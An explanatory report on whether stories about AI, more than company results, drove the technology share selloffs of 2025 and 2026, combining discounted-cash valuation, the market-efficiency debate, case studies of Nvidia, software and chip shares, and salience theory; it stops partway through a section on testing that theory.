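# How stories about AI outweigh company results in technology selloffs

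## What a share price contains, and why results alone cannot settle it

A selloff is a steep fall in share prices over days or weeks, when many more people want to sell than buy. Technology shares have gone through selloffs with no obvious cause in the companies' own figures. Sales and profits held steady or grew, but the story about what artificial intelligence would do to the business had changed. Software shares fell in this way in early 2026, and chip makers' shares in the autumn. A vivid story may have led investors to overlook the reported figures, or investors may have seen damage coming that the figures could not yet show. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what goes into a share price.

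### Terms

A company's *fundamentals* are the cash its owners can expect it to earn for them and the operating data used to estimate it, such as orders, renewals and profit margins. Last quarter's profit matters because it is evidence about later profits.

In this report, a *narrative*, or story, links events by cause and effect and ends in a prediction. *Narratives in Economics*, by Roos and Reccius, finds no accepted definition and proposes one built around a story that makes sense of events. *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews* (Taibi and Osterrieder, 2026) surveys research on financial narratives and finds that much of it reduces them to topic counts or to sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative. The causal links matter here. "Firms will employ fewer people, so they will buy fewer software licences, so revenue will shrink" is a narrative,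 unlike "AI is bad for software", which only expresses a mood, and an analyst can check each of its links.

*Investor sentiment* is unwarranted optimism or pessimism, which Baker and Wurgler (2007), in *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market*, define as a belief about future cash flows and risks that is "not justified by the facts at hand". A narrative, by contrast, may well be true. *Mispricing* is a gap between a share's price and the value that an unbiased reading of public information would support. In the models Baker and Wurgler describe, mispricing requires both a shift in sentiment among some investors and something that stops better-informed traders from betting against them, such as the cost or risk of the trade. They expect the largest gaps in shares that are hardest to value. Investors can defend almost any price for a young firm with no profits and enormous prospects, but they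 have less room with a firm that has steady dividends and a long record. Large technology companies resemble the young firm only in part, since many have long records and high profits but owe much of their value to growth.

### The price as discounted cash

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will pay its owners over its life. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because the buyer has to wait and the money may never come. Investors therefore *discount* it: for each year of waiting they divide by 1 + r, where r is the yearly return they demand. If next year's payment is D and payments then grow at a constant rate g, the value is

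D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

and this series adds up to

**P = D / (r − g)**

provided that g is smaller than r; otherwise the sum has no finite value. No real company grows at one rate for ever. The formula is useful because it isolates what moves a price.

| Discount rate (r) | Long-run growth (g) | Price | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | 25 × D | – |
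| 9% | 4% | 20 × D | −20% |
| 9% | 3% | 16.7 × D | −33% |
| 10% | 5% | 20 × D | −20% |

D is the same in every row. A company's share price could fall by a fifth after it reported exactly the quarterly results everyone expected, if investors came to believe its cash would grow by 4% a year instead of 5%. D would have to rise by 25% to make up that loss through current results alone, or by 50% in the 3% case.

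The timing of the cash explains why. In the first row, the next five years of payments make up only about 17% of the price, which is 1 − (1.05/1.09)⁵. Next year's payment makes up less than 4%, and payments beyond the tenth year make up 69%. If the company pays 10% more next year than investors had assumed and later payments stay the same, the price should rise by roughly 0.4%. In practice, good results often move prices by much more, because investors treat them as a sign of later years. But an investor who comes to believe that the 2030s will look nothing like the 2020s can no longer make that inference. A good quarter therefore cannot refute a story about the 2030s, though it can count against a story in which customers are already leaving.

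Market prices show a similar tilt towards the distant future. Traders can buy futures on the dividends of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In late January 2024, according to Interactive Brokers' *Equities Lackluster Dividends for the Next Decade*, the contracts priced the next decade of dividends at 641 index points, when the index stood near 4,900. That is about 13% of the price, and discounting would lower the share further. At the start of 2017 the figures were 497 and 2,270, or about 22%. A broker's market commentary is a weak source, and dividends understate what owners receive, since companies also buy back shares. Still, the index more than doubled while the next decade's expected dividends rose by 29%, so much of the rise has to be explained by expectations for the more distant future and by the discount rate.

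The discount rate deserves as much attention as growth. In the last row of the table, forecasts are unchanged, but the price is 20% lower because investors demand a return of 10% a year instead of 9%. The fall is that large only because the higher rate applies in every year. A Federal Reserve working paper calculates the effect of a change in a single year: if payments from year ten onwards make up 90% of a price, raising the discount rate for year ten alone by one percentage point lowers the price by about 0.9%. A story about AI could also lower a share price by raising the discount rate. Investors might keep the same central forecast of a company's cash but become less sure of it, and so want a higher return for holding the share.

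### The case that prices are about right

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the efficient-market view its standard form. Fama (1970) wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* that prices in an efficient market "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane (2013) explains in *Eugene Fama* that competition produces this result, because traders who learn that a share will be worth more try to buy it and bid up the price until it reflects the news. Nobody should therefore be able to predict price changes. Cochrane points out that an efficient market can still crash, as long as the crash was not predictable.

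On this view, shares can fall while results hold up because investors have learned something about later years. They reprice the shares in an afternoon, but the effect will appear in the accounts only when those years are reported.

Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls the extreme version of the efficient-market hypothesis "surely false" because information and trading cost money. He finds a weaker version more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. In a later interview on The Joe Walker Podcast, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he granted that a single share can "get out of line" if enough people pile into it, but called such cases exceptions.

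Fama has evidence for treating them as exceptions. He reviewed a 1986 paper by Kenneth French and Richard Roll on temporary pricing errors, the kind that uninformed trading creates and later trading undoes. French and Roll estimated that these errors made up at most 11.7% of the daily variance in returns for the average share on the New York Stock Exchange, or 4.1% after correcting for the bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes.

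### The case that prices move too much

A share price can be hard to predict and still be wrong. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler made this point in a debate that Knowledge at Wharton reported. He split market efficiency into the claim that there is no free lunch, which he largely accepted, and the claim that the price is right, which does not follow from it. If a share's true value never changed while its price drifted away and back over several years, every price movement would be an error. But the price would look random from day to day, and a test on daily returns would find almost nothing wrong.

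Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, looked for a test that could detect such a share by measuring the size of price movements rather than their predictability. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), he calculated what a buyer who knew all future dividends would have paid for the Standard and Poor's index in each year from 1871. If the market is efficient, the actual price is the best available forecast of this perfect-foresight value. The value then equals the price plus an error unrelated to the price, so prices should vary no more than the value does.

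Prices swung far more than the perfect-foresight value. With the growth trend removed, the standard deviation of the index was 50.1, against 9.0 for the perfect-foresight value. For a version of the Dow Jones average from 1928, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Across all his tests, prices moved five to thirteen times too much. Even during the Great Depression, Standard and Poor's dividends were 10 to 25% below their long-run path in only four years, far too small a shortfall to justify the crash of 1929 to 1932. Changing discount rates could explain the gap only if they had ranged from about −4% to 13.5% after inflation.

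Shiller acknowledged one possible objection, that investors may have had good reason to fear disasters that never came. He doubted it because a century had passed without a large enough disaster, but he admitted that statistics could not rule it out. The objection matters for stories about AI because a price that falls on the prospect of ruin can be the right price even if the ruin never happens.

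Critics objected that managers smooth dividends, so dividends understate how much the business fluctuates. Shiller (2003), in *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance*, replied by citing later tests that relaxed his assumptions. In one of them, Kenneth West estimated that the variance of price surprises was four to twenty times its theoretical ceiling. Shiller concedes in a footnote that the efficient-market model fits somewhat better if the growth rate of dividends drifts over time. This is a significant concession because that growth rate is the g in the formula.

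Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2024) have since made a related case in *There is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*. They reproduce American share prices from 1929 to 2023 with a constant discount rate and modest news about long-run dividends. The result depends on how much of the price comes from cash paid far in the future. In one of their two models, the puzzle disappears if shares normally cost 45 or more times their yearly dividend, and comes back if they cost 20 or 25 times. They answered Shiller's question "No" in 2024 and "not necessarily" in a revised version. Anghel and Caraiani (2021) conclude, as their title puts it, that *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*. The dispute is partly about how much investors could reasonably have learned about the far future, an amount nobody observes directly.

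Most of this evidence concerns the whole market. The share prices of individual companies seem to reflect later profits better. Paul Samuelson suggested that the market is "micro efficient but macro inefficient", and Shiller cites a supporting finding that later profits explain 75 to 80% of the differences between firms in the ratio of accounting value to market value. A story about AI tends to affect a whole industry at once, which is more than one company but less than the market, so neither body of evidence applies directly.

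### The joint-hypothesis problem

Anyone who calls a share price wrong needs a way to work out the right one, which requires a model of the return investors should demand for the risk they bear. Any test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of that model. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates it with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market. If a researcher finds that something else also predicts returns, market efficiency and the model can't both be right. Investors may have made mistakes, or the model may have left out a risk they care about, but the finding doesn't show which.

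In a small example from the table above, growth of 4% with a discount rate of 9% gives the same price as growth of 5% with a discount rate of 10%. When a price falls, an observer who is sure that risk has not changed will see a drastic cut in expected growth and may call it panic, while another will see a reasonable rise in the discount rate because of new uncertainty.

A later recovery also cannot show whether a selloff was a mistake. If investors demand higher returns for a while, the price drops first and then climbs as they earn those returns. A panic that wears off produces the same pattern. Fama considers the two "indistinguishable" in tests on past prices. Cochrane adds another explanation, in which funds trading with borrowed money lose heavily and have to sell when there are few buyers, and notes that all these explanations fit the facts so far. So the recovery of software shares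 later in 2026 does not prove that their earlier price was a mistake, nor can we conclude that sellers of chip shares showed foresight because those shares had not recovered by early December.

Some tests depend less than others on the right model of yearly returns. A fair return of 9% a year comes to under 0.04% per trading day, so when a share loses 10% in an afternoon, the choice of model hardly matters. For this reason Fama regards event studies, which track prices in the days around an announcement, as the most direct evidence on efficiency, and finds it mostly favourable. Event studies are good at showing how quickly a price responded and whether it kept drifting, but much worse at showing that the first jump was the right size. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, argues that such tests cannot reveal whether bubbles also affect prices.

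Baker and Wurgler compare different kinds of share. After periods of high sentiment, risky and speculative shares earned less on average than safe ones. Under the standard models they should always offer higher expected returns, so this pattern is hard to explain as a reward for risk, and it is the sort that mispricing would produce.

### What it would mean for a story to drown out fundamentals

If a new AI system can do work that a company now charges for, shareholders can expect less cash from the company in 2032, regardless of last quarter's results. In that case, investors have learned about the company's fundamentals from the story about AI, and a share price that didn't change would be wrong.

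A story *drowns out* fundamentals when the price moves further than the evidence for the story supports, because investors give operating data less weight than the data deserve. How much weight the data deserve depends on how relevant they are to the story. An investor can reasonably discount a strong quarter if it has little bearing on 2032. But an investor who sells in the belief that customers are cancelling now, without checking renewal figures that show them staying, has overlooked relevant evidence.

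If a share price fell again when a newspaper retold information that had been public for a month, that would suggest the story was drowning out company results. So would similar falls across companies when the supposed threat reaches some of them and barely touches others. A rebound without fresh news about the business would add to the evidence if it went beyond a plausible reward for risk. But if orders or renewals later weakened in the way the story had predicted, and at the firms it had singled out, that would suggest investors had shown foresight.

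Either camp can explain a price move after it has happened. On The Joe Walker Podcast, Fama said that people who propose such causal theories must state them first and then check them against what happens next. For a story about AI and software, that means writing down what it implies for next year's renewals before the companies report them.

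## The AI selloffs of 2025 and 2026 beside company results

Between January 2025 and December 2026, fears about AI set off three large selloffs in technology shares. In January 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of the chips that run AI models, lost a sixth of its value in a day. Software companies' shares slid from January to April 2026 and recovered later in the year. Chip makers' shares then fell steeply in October and November 2026 and had regained little of the loss by early December.

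Published totals for these episodes differ because writers use different indexes and count from different days. On 12 October 2026, for example, a CNBC presenter said software shares had risen more than 50% in six months. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) compared that figure with IGV, an exchange-traded fund of software shares, which had gained 41%. The *software index* below is the S&P 500 software and services index, which covers large American companies. The *chip index* is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, also called the SOX.

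### DeepSeek and Nvidia, January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released a language model called V3 and said the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. A week later DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US download chart.

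At the time, American technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres filled largely with Nvidia's chips. Many investors reasoned that if a small laboratory could match the leaders with far less computing power, those companies would need fewer chips and Nvidia's growth would slow. Others expected demand for chips to stay high. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it.

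On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The chip index fell about 9%.

Nvidia's financial quarter had ended the day before the selloff. On 26 February it reported revenue of $39.3 billion for that quarter, 78% more than a year earlier. It forecast about $43 billion for the next quarter and then took in $44.1 billion. In early February two of its big customers, Alphabet and Amazon, had announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above what either had spent in 2024. These figures showed that customers were not cutting back in the months after R1 appeared, but could not establish how many chips they would want in 2030.

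Nvidia's shares rose 9% the day after the fall, and by the third week of February they were within 2% of their old price. They then fell below $95 in early April, when investors were worried about American tariffs and export controls, and did not close above their pre-DeepSeek price until June. The DeepSeek scare therefore lasted about a month or almost five months, depending on which recovery is counted, but the longer period includes the effects of a trade dispute unrelated to DeepSeek.

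### Software, January to April 2026

A year later, investors feared that AI would replace software companies' products. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. On 30 January Anthropic added eleven free plugins, most for a particular job function such as sales, financial analysis or legal review, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

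Investors worried that companies would use AI to write their own programs instead of renting them. An example had already appeared in December, when Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wrote that his company had dropped a content management system from a firm called Sanity and built its own, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. A Sanity spokesman replied that its product also had features Cursor's version could not easily match, such as helping teams work together.

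Another worry was about *seat-based pricing*, which charges for software by the number of people who use it. If an agent does the work of several employees, the customer needs fewer seats, however good the software is. Ehsan suggests this helps explain why strong software companies fell alongside weak ones.

The steepest falls came on Tuesday 3 February, four days after the plugins appeared. The software index lost 4%, or more than $285 billion according to DeepLearning.AI, and JPMorgan's software index lost 7%. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell nearly 20%. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal research service, fell 16%. London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which earns much of its revenue from financial data, fell sharply.

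Lee and Salve (2026), in *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*, reported for CNBC that ServiceNow and Salesforce each fell about 7% that day and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, nearly 11%. That brought losses for the year to 28% for ServiceNow, almost 26% for Salesforce and more than 34% for Intuit. Before that Tuesday, ServiceNow had therefore already lost about 23% of its value, Salesforce about 20% and Intuit about 26%. The plugins gave investors a reason to sell, but the shares had already been falling for a month.

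The selling then spread to Europe and Asia. In London, the information company RELX lost more than 14% on the Tuesday. On the Wednesday, the Japanese technology firm TIS fell almost 16%, and China's Kingdee fell more than 12%. Indian technology companies had been among Tuesday's biggest gainers because India had just announced a trade deal with the United States, but on Wednesday their index was down 5.8%.

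Ed Yardeni, who runs a market research firm, told CNBC that it was too soon to judge how useful the new AI tools would be, but that investors had "decided to cut the valuation multiples of software stocks". A valuation multiple is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, so a lower multiple means that investors pay less for the same profit. Vey-Sern Ling, an adviser at the bank UBP, thought software companies would have to show that AI could add to their growth, and that this might take longer than usual because investors were so sceptical. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies named the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's term for programs sold by subscription over the web.

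Further announcements moved prices through February. On 20 February, Anthropic released a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell. Investors also began to fear for trucking companies, and a fictional scenario from the firm Citrini Research added to the selling. By 23 February the software index was 25% below its 12 January level. The next day Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from several companies it had seemed to threaten, including Salesforce, Intuit and Docusign. Software shares jumped but did not recover all their losses.

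*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026), a Reuters report, puts the software index's fall at more than 26% from late January to its April low. The two figures cover overlapping stretches of the same fall, so adding them would count part of it twice. Together, they suggest that most of the fall had happened by late February and that the index then stayed low for weeks.

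Software companies still appeared to be growing. ServiceNow reported on 28 January that its subscription revenue had grown 21% in the last quarter of 2025. At the end of March, when share prices were near their lowest, analysts still expected software companies' earnings to grow 13.8% in 2026. By early October, they had raised that forecast to 20.6%.

### The software recovery and its limits

Reuters dates the recovery to late June. The software index had its best quarter since the spring of 2020 between July and September, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% for the year. It rose despite unfavourable interest rates. Moadel (2026) reports in *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* that software shares climbed on 23 September even though other technology shares were falling and yields on long-term US government bonds were at their highest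 in nearly two decades. Higher yields usually raise the discount rate, which reduces the value of shares.

Opinion had turned by then. Rebecca Wettemann, who heads the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. In August, when Salesforce's shares were still about 20% down for the year, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) had called the selloff a misguided panic. It cited Agentforce, Salesforce's own line of AI agents, whose yearly revenue had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. That is still only about 3% of the company's sales. The paper also describes how pessimists changed their argument. Early in the year they said software companies would become obsolete, but by August they said these companies would have to spend more to win customers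 and could charge them less.

Investors continued to sell on bad news about AI. On 26 August Intuit fell 12%, and Adobe and ServiceNow fell 3%. A headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives* attributed Intuit's fall to fears that AI disruption was spreading from its tax software to its bookkeeping software. Late in the summer investors withdrew $700 million from IGV in a single session. Results from the data company Snowflake lifted the sector within hours, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software*.

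A rough calculation suggests that rising earnings forecasts, which Reuters links to the recovery, account for only a small part of it. If expected growth for 2026 goes from 13.8% to 20.6%, expected profit rises by about 6%, while IGV gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October. The fund and the index hold different companies and the dates don't quite match, but most of the gain has to come from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit. Ehsan reaches the same view and warns that one season of weak company forecasts could undo such a gain. So investors' willingness to pay for software profits seems to have changed much more than profit forecasts did, first falling and then rising. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expected the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a larger threat.

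Salesforce issued a weak forecast on 2 December, although its results for the quarter just ended beat analysts' expectations. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reported revenue of $11.63 billion against an expected $11.47 billion, and adjusted earnings of $4.14 a share against an expected $3.44. The company forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, and the midpoint of that range was 1% below what analysts had hoped for. The shares fell more than 10% in evening trading.

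The rest of Salesforce's results were mixed. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts revenue growth at 13%, but $470 million of the revenue came from Informatica, which Salesforce had bought since the same quarter a year earlier. Without Informatica, revenue grew between 8% and 9%. Net income fell 2.5%, but earnings per share rose 13% because the company had roughly 14% fewer shares. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 33%.

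The measure most relevant to the fear about seats is revenue that customers have signed for but Salesforce has not yet booked. The company expected the portion of that revenue due soonest to grow 9% in the next quarter, and analysts had wanted 11%. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called seats "durable". An investor could read these numbers as a large company maturing or as an early sign that the pessimists were right about growth.

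By then software companies' shares were no longer moving together. In the week to 4 December Microsoft lost 8.7%, while the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike gained 27% and 23%, according to *Beneath the Index*, in the market newsletter Der Stieg (2026). Microsoft is so much larger that its fall took 38 points off the S&P 500, more than twice what the other two added. In *US SECTORS CALL*, Yardeni (2026) attributes the security companies' gains to a joint statement in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged organisations to adopt new encryption quickly. Investors had sold security shares in February because they feared competition from AI. By October CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Fortinet had more than doubled for the year, with customers spending heavily on security as AI spread.

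### Chips, June to December 2026

Chip makers had a very different year. The chip index more than doubled from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,635 on 22 June. It lost 20.6% in July and recovered part of that by the end of September. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports further losses of 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. The index had not fallen by more than 10% in two successive months since 2008. On 30 November it stood at 9,439, which was 35.5% below the record but still up 33% for the year.

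Chip investors now feared that AI products would bring in too little money, whereas software investors had worried that AI would do too much. Revenue from AI products pays for data centres, which creates demand for processors, memory and the machines that make them. If the companies selling AI took in less than they had planned, they would cut their building budgets and chip makers would lose orders. Christopher Wood, head of equity strategy at Jefferies, described the fear as a belief that the spending boom had passed its peak.

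The largest fall came on Thursday 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. The chip index lost 12.25% in its worst day since March 2020 and closed at 9,011. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) connects the fall to a Democratic victory that led investors to reconsider the AI boom. Voters had also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%, the memory maker Micron 17.5% and the equipment maker Lam Research 16.4%. Nvidia lost 9.3%, which left it down 2.6% for 2026, but the chip index was still up 27% because other companies had supplied most of that year's boom.

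Prices then swung sharply in both directions. By 13 November the index was back at 10,146, about 1% below its level before the crash. It then fell 10.73% on 20 November and 7.88% on 24 November, according to *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). With the fall on 5 November, those losses compound to 28%. The index lost only 11.7% over the month, so it must have gained about 22% across the remaining sessions.

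The effect of a story about AI spending is hard to isolate in these weeks because there was a lot of real news. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) calls the resignation the main driver of selling on 16 November. Investors first bought shares in Nvidia's competitors, expecting them to win customers, but soon sold them again. AMD fell about 9% on 13 November and about another 4% on the 16th. If investors had seen the resignation as only Nvidia's problem, its rivals should have held their gains.

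Other news bore directly on long-run growth. The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI processors by about 28% for 2028 and about 40% for 2030, citing weaker demand, tighter financing and closer attention from regulators. Investors who accepted those numbers had reason to sell, however good the current quarter was. But the forecast is also a judgement, and SemiAnalysis may have been responding to some of the same worries as investors.

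The yield on ten-year American government bonds also rose, from a low of 4.80% earlier in the month to 5.13% on 16 November. If investors added the whole increase to the return they demand in every future year, a share valued with a discount rate of 9% and long-run growth of 5% would fall by about 8%. That estimate is generous, since a rise in yields may not last. Even so, higher yields could account for a noticeable part of November's losses without any change in beliefs about AI.

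Some of the news concerned individual companies. A judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are accused of holding back memory supply to raise prices. A broker downgraded Broadcom, and a short seller, who profits when a share falls, published a critical report on AMD. Anthropic went public on 19 November in a record-breaking offering, and its shares were down more than 6.5% before trading opened the next morning. Its filing included spending commitments of $900.9 billion, about half due within five years. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research doubted that the company's revenue was growing fast enough to justify its valuation.

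Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), a Dow Jones report from the morning of 20 November, collects analysts' explanations. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB pointed to "animal spirits" and worries about financing costs, excessive spending and possible legislation. Wood said that investors were selling "in spite of a lack of any compelling evidence as yet" that spending had peaked. But he thought that if Nvidia stopped financing young cloud companies that buy its chips, as investors feared, the most speculative part of the demand for computing power could disappear.

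Investors could get only partial answers from company data. Nvidia was due to report on 17 November, its first results under the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. It later announced that it would miss the 4 December deadline for its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that American companies file with the regulator, and that it expected to file by 9 December. Investors worried about Nvidia's financing would look in the 10-Q, because its notes cover a company's commitments, investments and largest customers. Broadcom had beaten analysts' estimates eight quarters in a row, yet its shares had dropped 13% after the latest report. In November, Broadcom's shares fell less than 1%, while Nvidia's fell 25% and Marvell's 26%. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) notes that chip companies were still describing strong demand from AI and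 data centres, but a company's own press releases are weak evidence of what its customers will do next year.

Two weeks after Wood's remark, The Wall Street Journal reported a figure that supported the pessimists. OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. On 4 December the chip index fell 6.4% to 9,362, a day after closing above 10,000 for the first time since mid-November. The revenue figure came from a press report, not audited accounts, and covers one company over two months. But it concerns the money that AI products bring in, which was the first link in the chain that chip investors were worried about.

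Despite that fall, the index ended the week 1.9% higher. Micron gained 12.4% and AMD 6.3% that week, while Nvidia lost 7.8% as senators questioned Huang about chip exports.

### The three episodes side by side

The last row of the table shows the cut in expected long-run growth that would produce each price fall. It uses the formula for valuing a company that grows at a constant rate, starting from a discount rate of 9% and growth of 5%. A higher discount rate could have lowered prices by the same amount, so the row is only a guide to scale.

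| | DeepSeek, 2025 | Software, 2026 | Chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Cheaper AI models will need fewer chips | Customers will build their own software or need fewer seats | AI spending has passed its peak |
| Trigger | R1, released 20 January, and the app's popularity a week later | Claude Cowork, 12 January, and its plugins, 30 January | No single one; the worst day followed the midterm elections of 3 November |
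| Price fall | Nvidia: 17% on 27 January | Software index: more than 26%, late January to April | Chip index: 35.5%, 22 June to 30 November |
| Company data | Nvidia's quarterly revenue up 78% | Expected 2026 earnings growth of 13.8% at the end of March | Broadcom ahead of estimates for eight quarters; OpenAI's revenue reportedly flat; Nvidia's 10-Q late |
| Other news | Tariffs and export controls, from the spring | Rising bond yields, during the recovery | Huang's exit and return, bond yields, lower spending forecasts, votes against data centres |
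| Later prices | Close to the old price in February, above it in June | Highest since November 2025 on 6 October; shares moving apart in December | 36% below the record on 4 December |
| Equivalent cut in long-run growth | 0.8 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |

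## What investors notice: salience and attention

Thomson Reuters' shares fell 16% on 3 February 2026, less than a week after ServiceNow reported 21% growth in subscription revenue. The revenue figure was probably better evidence of what software customers were doing. But people give more weight to unusual figures, and large companies rarely lose that much of their value in a day, while software companies often grow by about 20% in a year.

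*Salience* is how strongly something draws attention by standing out from its surroundings. Salience theory describes how much weight people give an outcome when they compare options. A separate line of research examines which shares investors look at in the first place. The two lead to opposite predictions about a share that has just fallen steeply.

### How contrast changes a choice

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) set out in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* to explain a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a later version of the puzzle, people choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a probability of 33%, $2,400 with a probability of 66%, and nothing with a probability of 1%. Most take the sure money, although the gamble is worth $2,409 on average. The experimenter then removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, which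 leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Most people now prefer the second option. Someone who weighed outcomes by their probabilities would not have switched, because both options lost the same thing.

According to the theory, people first compare each payoff with what the alternative would have paid in the same circumstances. The salience of the payoff is

**σ = |x − x̄| / (|x| + |x̄| + θ)**

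where x is the payoff, x̄ is the payoff it is compared with, and θ is a small positive number. When there are many alternatives, x̄ is their average. The top of the fraction measures contrast. The bottom makes a given gap less striking when both payoffs are large, much as people notice a $5 difference on a $10 lunch more than on a $500 flight. Without θ, any payoff of zero would get the highest possible score, whatever the alternative paid.

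People then rank the possible outcomes, with k = 1 for the most salient, k = 2 for the next, and so on. Finally they replace the true probability π of each outcome with a decision weight:

**decision weight = π × δᵏ / (the sum of π × δᵏ over all outcomes)**

δ lies between 0 and 1. When δ is 1, the weights equal the true probabilities. The lower δ is, the more weight shifts from other outcomes to the striking ones. Values of 0.1 for θ and 0.7 for δ fit experiments on long-shot gambles.

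In Allais's first choice, getting nothing when the alternative pays $2,400 has a salience score of almost 1, while getting $2,500 instead of $2,400 scores only 0.02. The bad outcome therefore ranks first, and its weight rises from 1% to 1.8%. This small increase lowers the apparent value of the gamble from $2,409 to about $2,398, just below the sure $2,400. In the second choice, the largest contrast is between winning $2,500 and getting nothing from the alternative, so people focus on the gain and take the riskier option.

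Prospect theory, the best-known earlier account of such choices, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory, people weight an outcome according to its probability and usually exaggerate small probabilities. In salience theory, they exaggerate a small probability only if the payoff attached to it stands out. Bordalo and colleagues tested in experiments cases where the two theories make different predictions, and the results favoured theirs.

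### Applying the theory to shares

For shares, x can be a company's return on a given day and x̄ the market's return. Suppose the market fell 1% on the day Thomson Reuters fell 16%. The score for Thomson Reuters is then 0.15 / (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.56. A share that falls 0.5% while the market falls 0.2% has a score of 0.003 / 0.107, or about 0.03.

The score depends heavily on the comparison. Nvidia's 17% fall on 27 January 2025 scores about 0.57 against a market down 1%, but 0.22 against the chip index, which fell about 9% that day. An investor who watches only chip makers would have found the fall much less remarkable than someone who watches the whole market.

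In *Salience and Asset Prices*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer extended the theory to the demand for risky assets. If investors are otherwise neutral about risk and do not discount the future, a share's price becomes

**P = E[x] + cov(ω, x)**

where E[x] is the expected payoff and ω is the decision weight of each outcome divided by its true probability. The second term is the covariance between these distortions and the payoffs. It is negative when the worst outcomes stand out most, and the share then sells for less than its expected payoff.

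Suppose a software company's shares will be worth $100 if AI doesn't affect its business and $20 if AI replaces its product, while the average company will be worth $100 either way. If the chance of replacement is 10%, the expected payoff is $92. With δ at 0.7, investors give the bad outcome a weight of about 14%, so they pay about $89. If they had not thought about AI before, the price drops from $100 to $89, and $8 of that $11 fall is justified.

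A lower δ, or a longer list of possible outcomes, would make the error larger. But the theory is limited because it takes the 10% chance of replacement as known. If a story persuades investors that the chance is 40%, the expected payoff drops to $68 before salience has any effect. Whether that price is wrong depends on where the 40% came from.

### Testing the theory on share returns

Researchers can't observe the outcomes investors have in mind, so a test on market data has to assume some. Cosemans and Frehen (2021), in *Salience theory and stock prices*, assumed that investors picture a share's future by recalling its recent daily returns. As they describe in an earlier draft (Cosemans and Frehen, 2017), they score each day of the past month by comparing the share's return with the average return of all shares, then rank the days and apply the weights.

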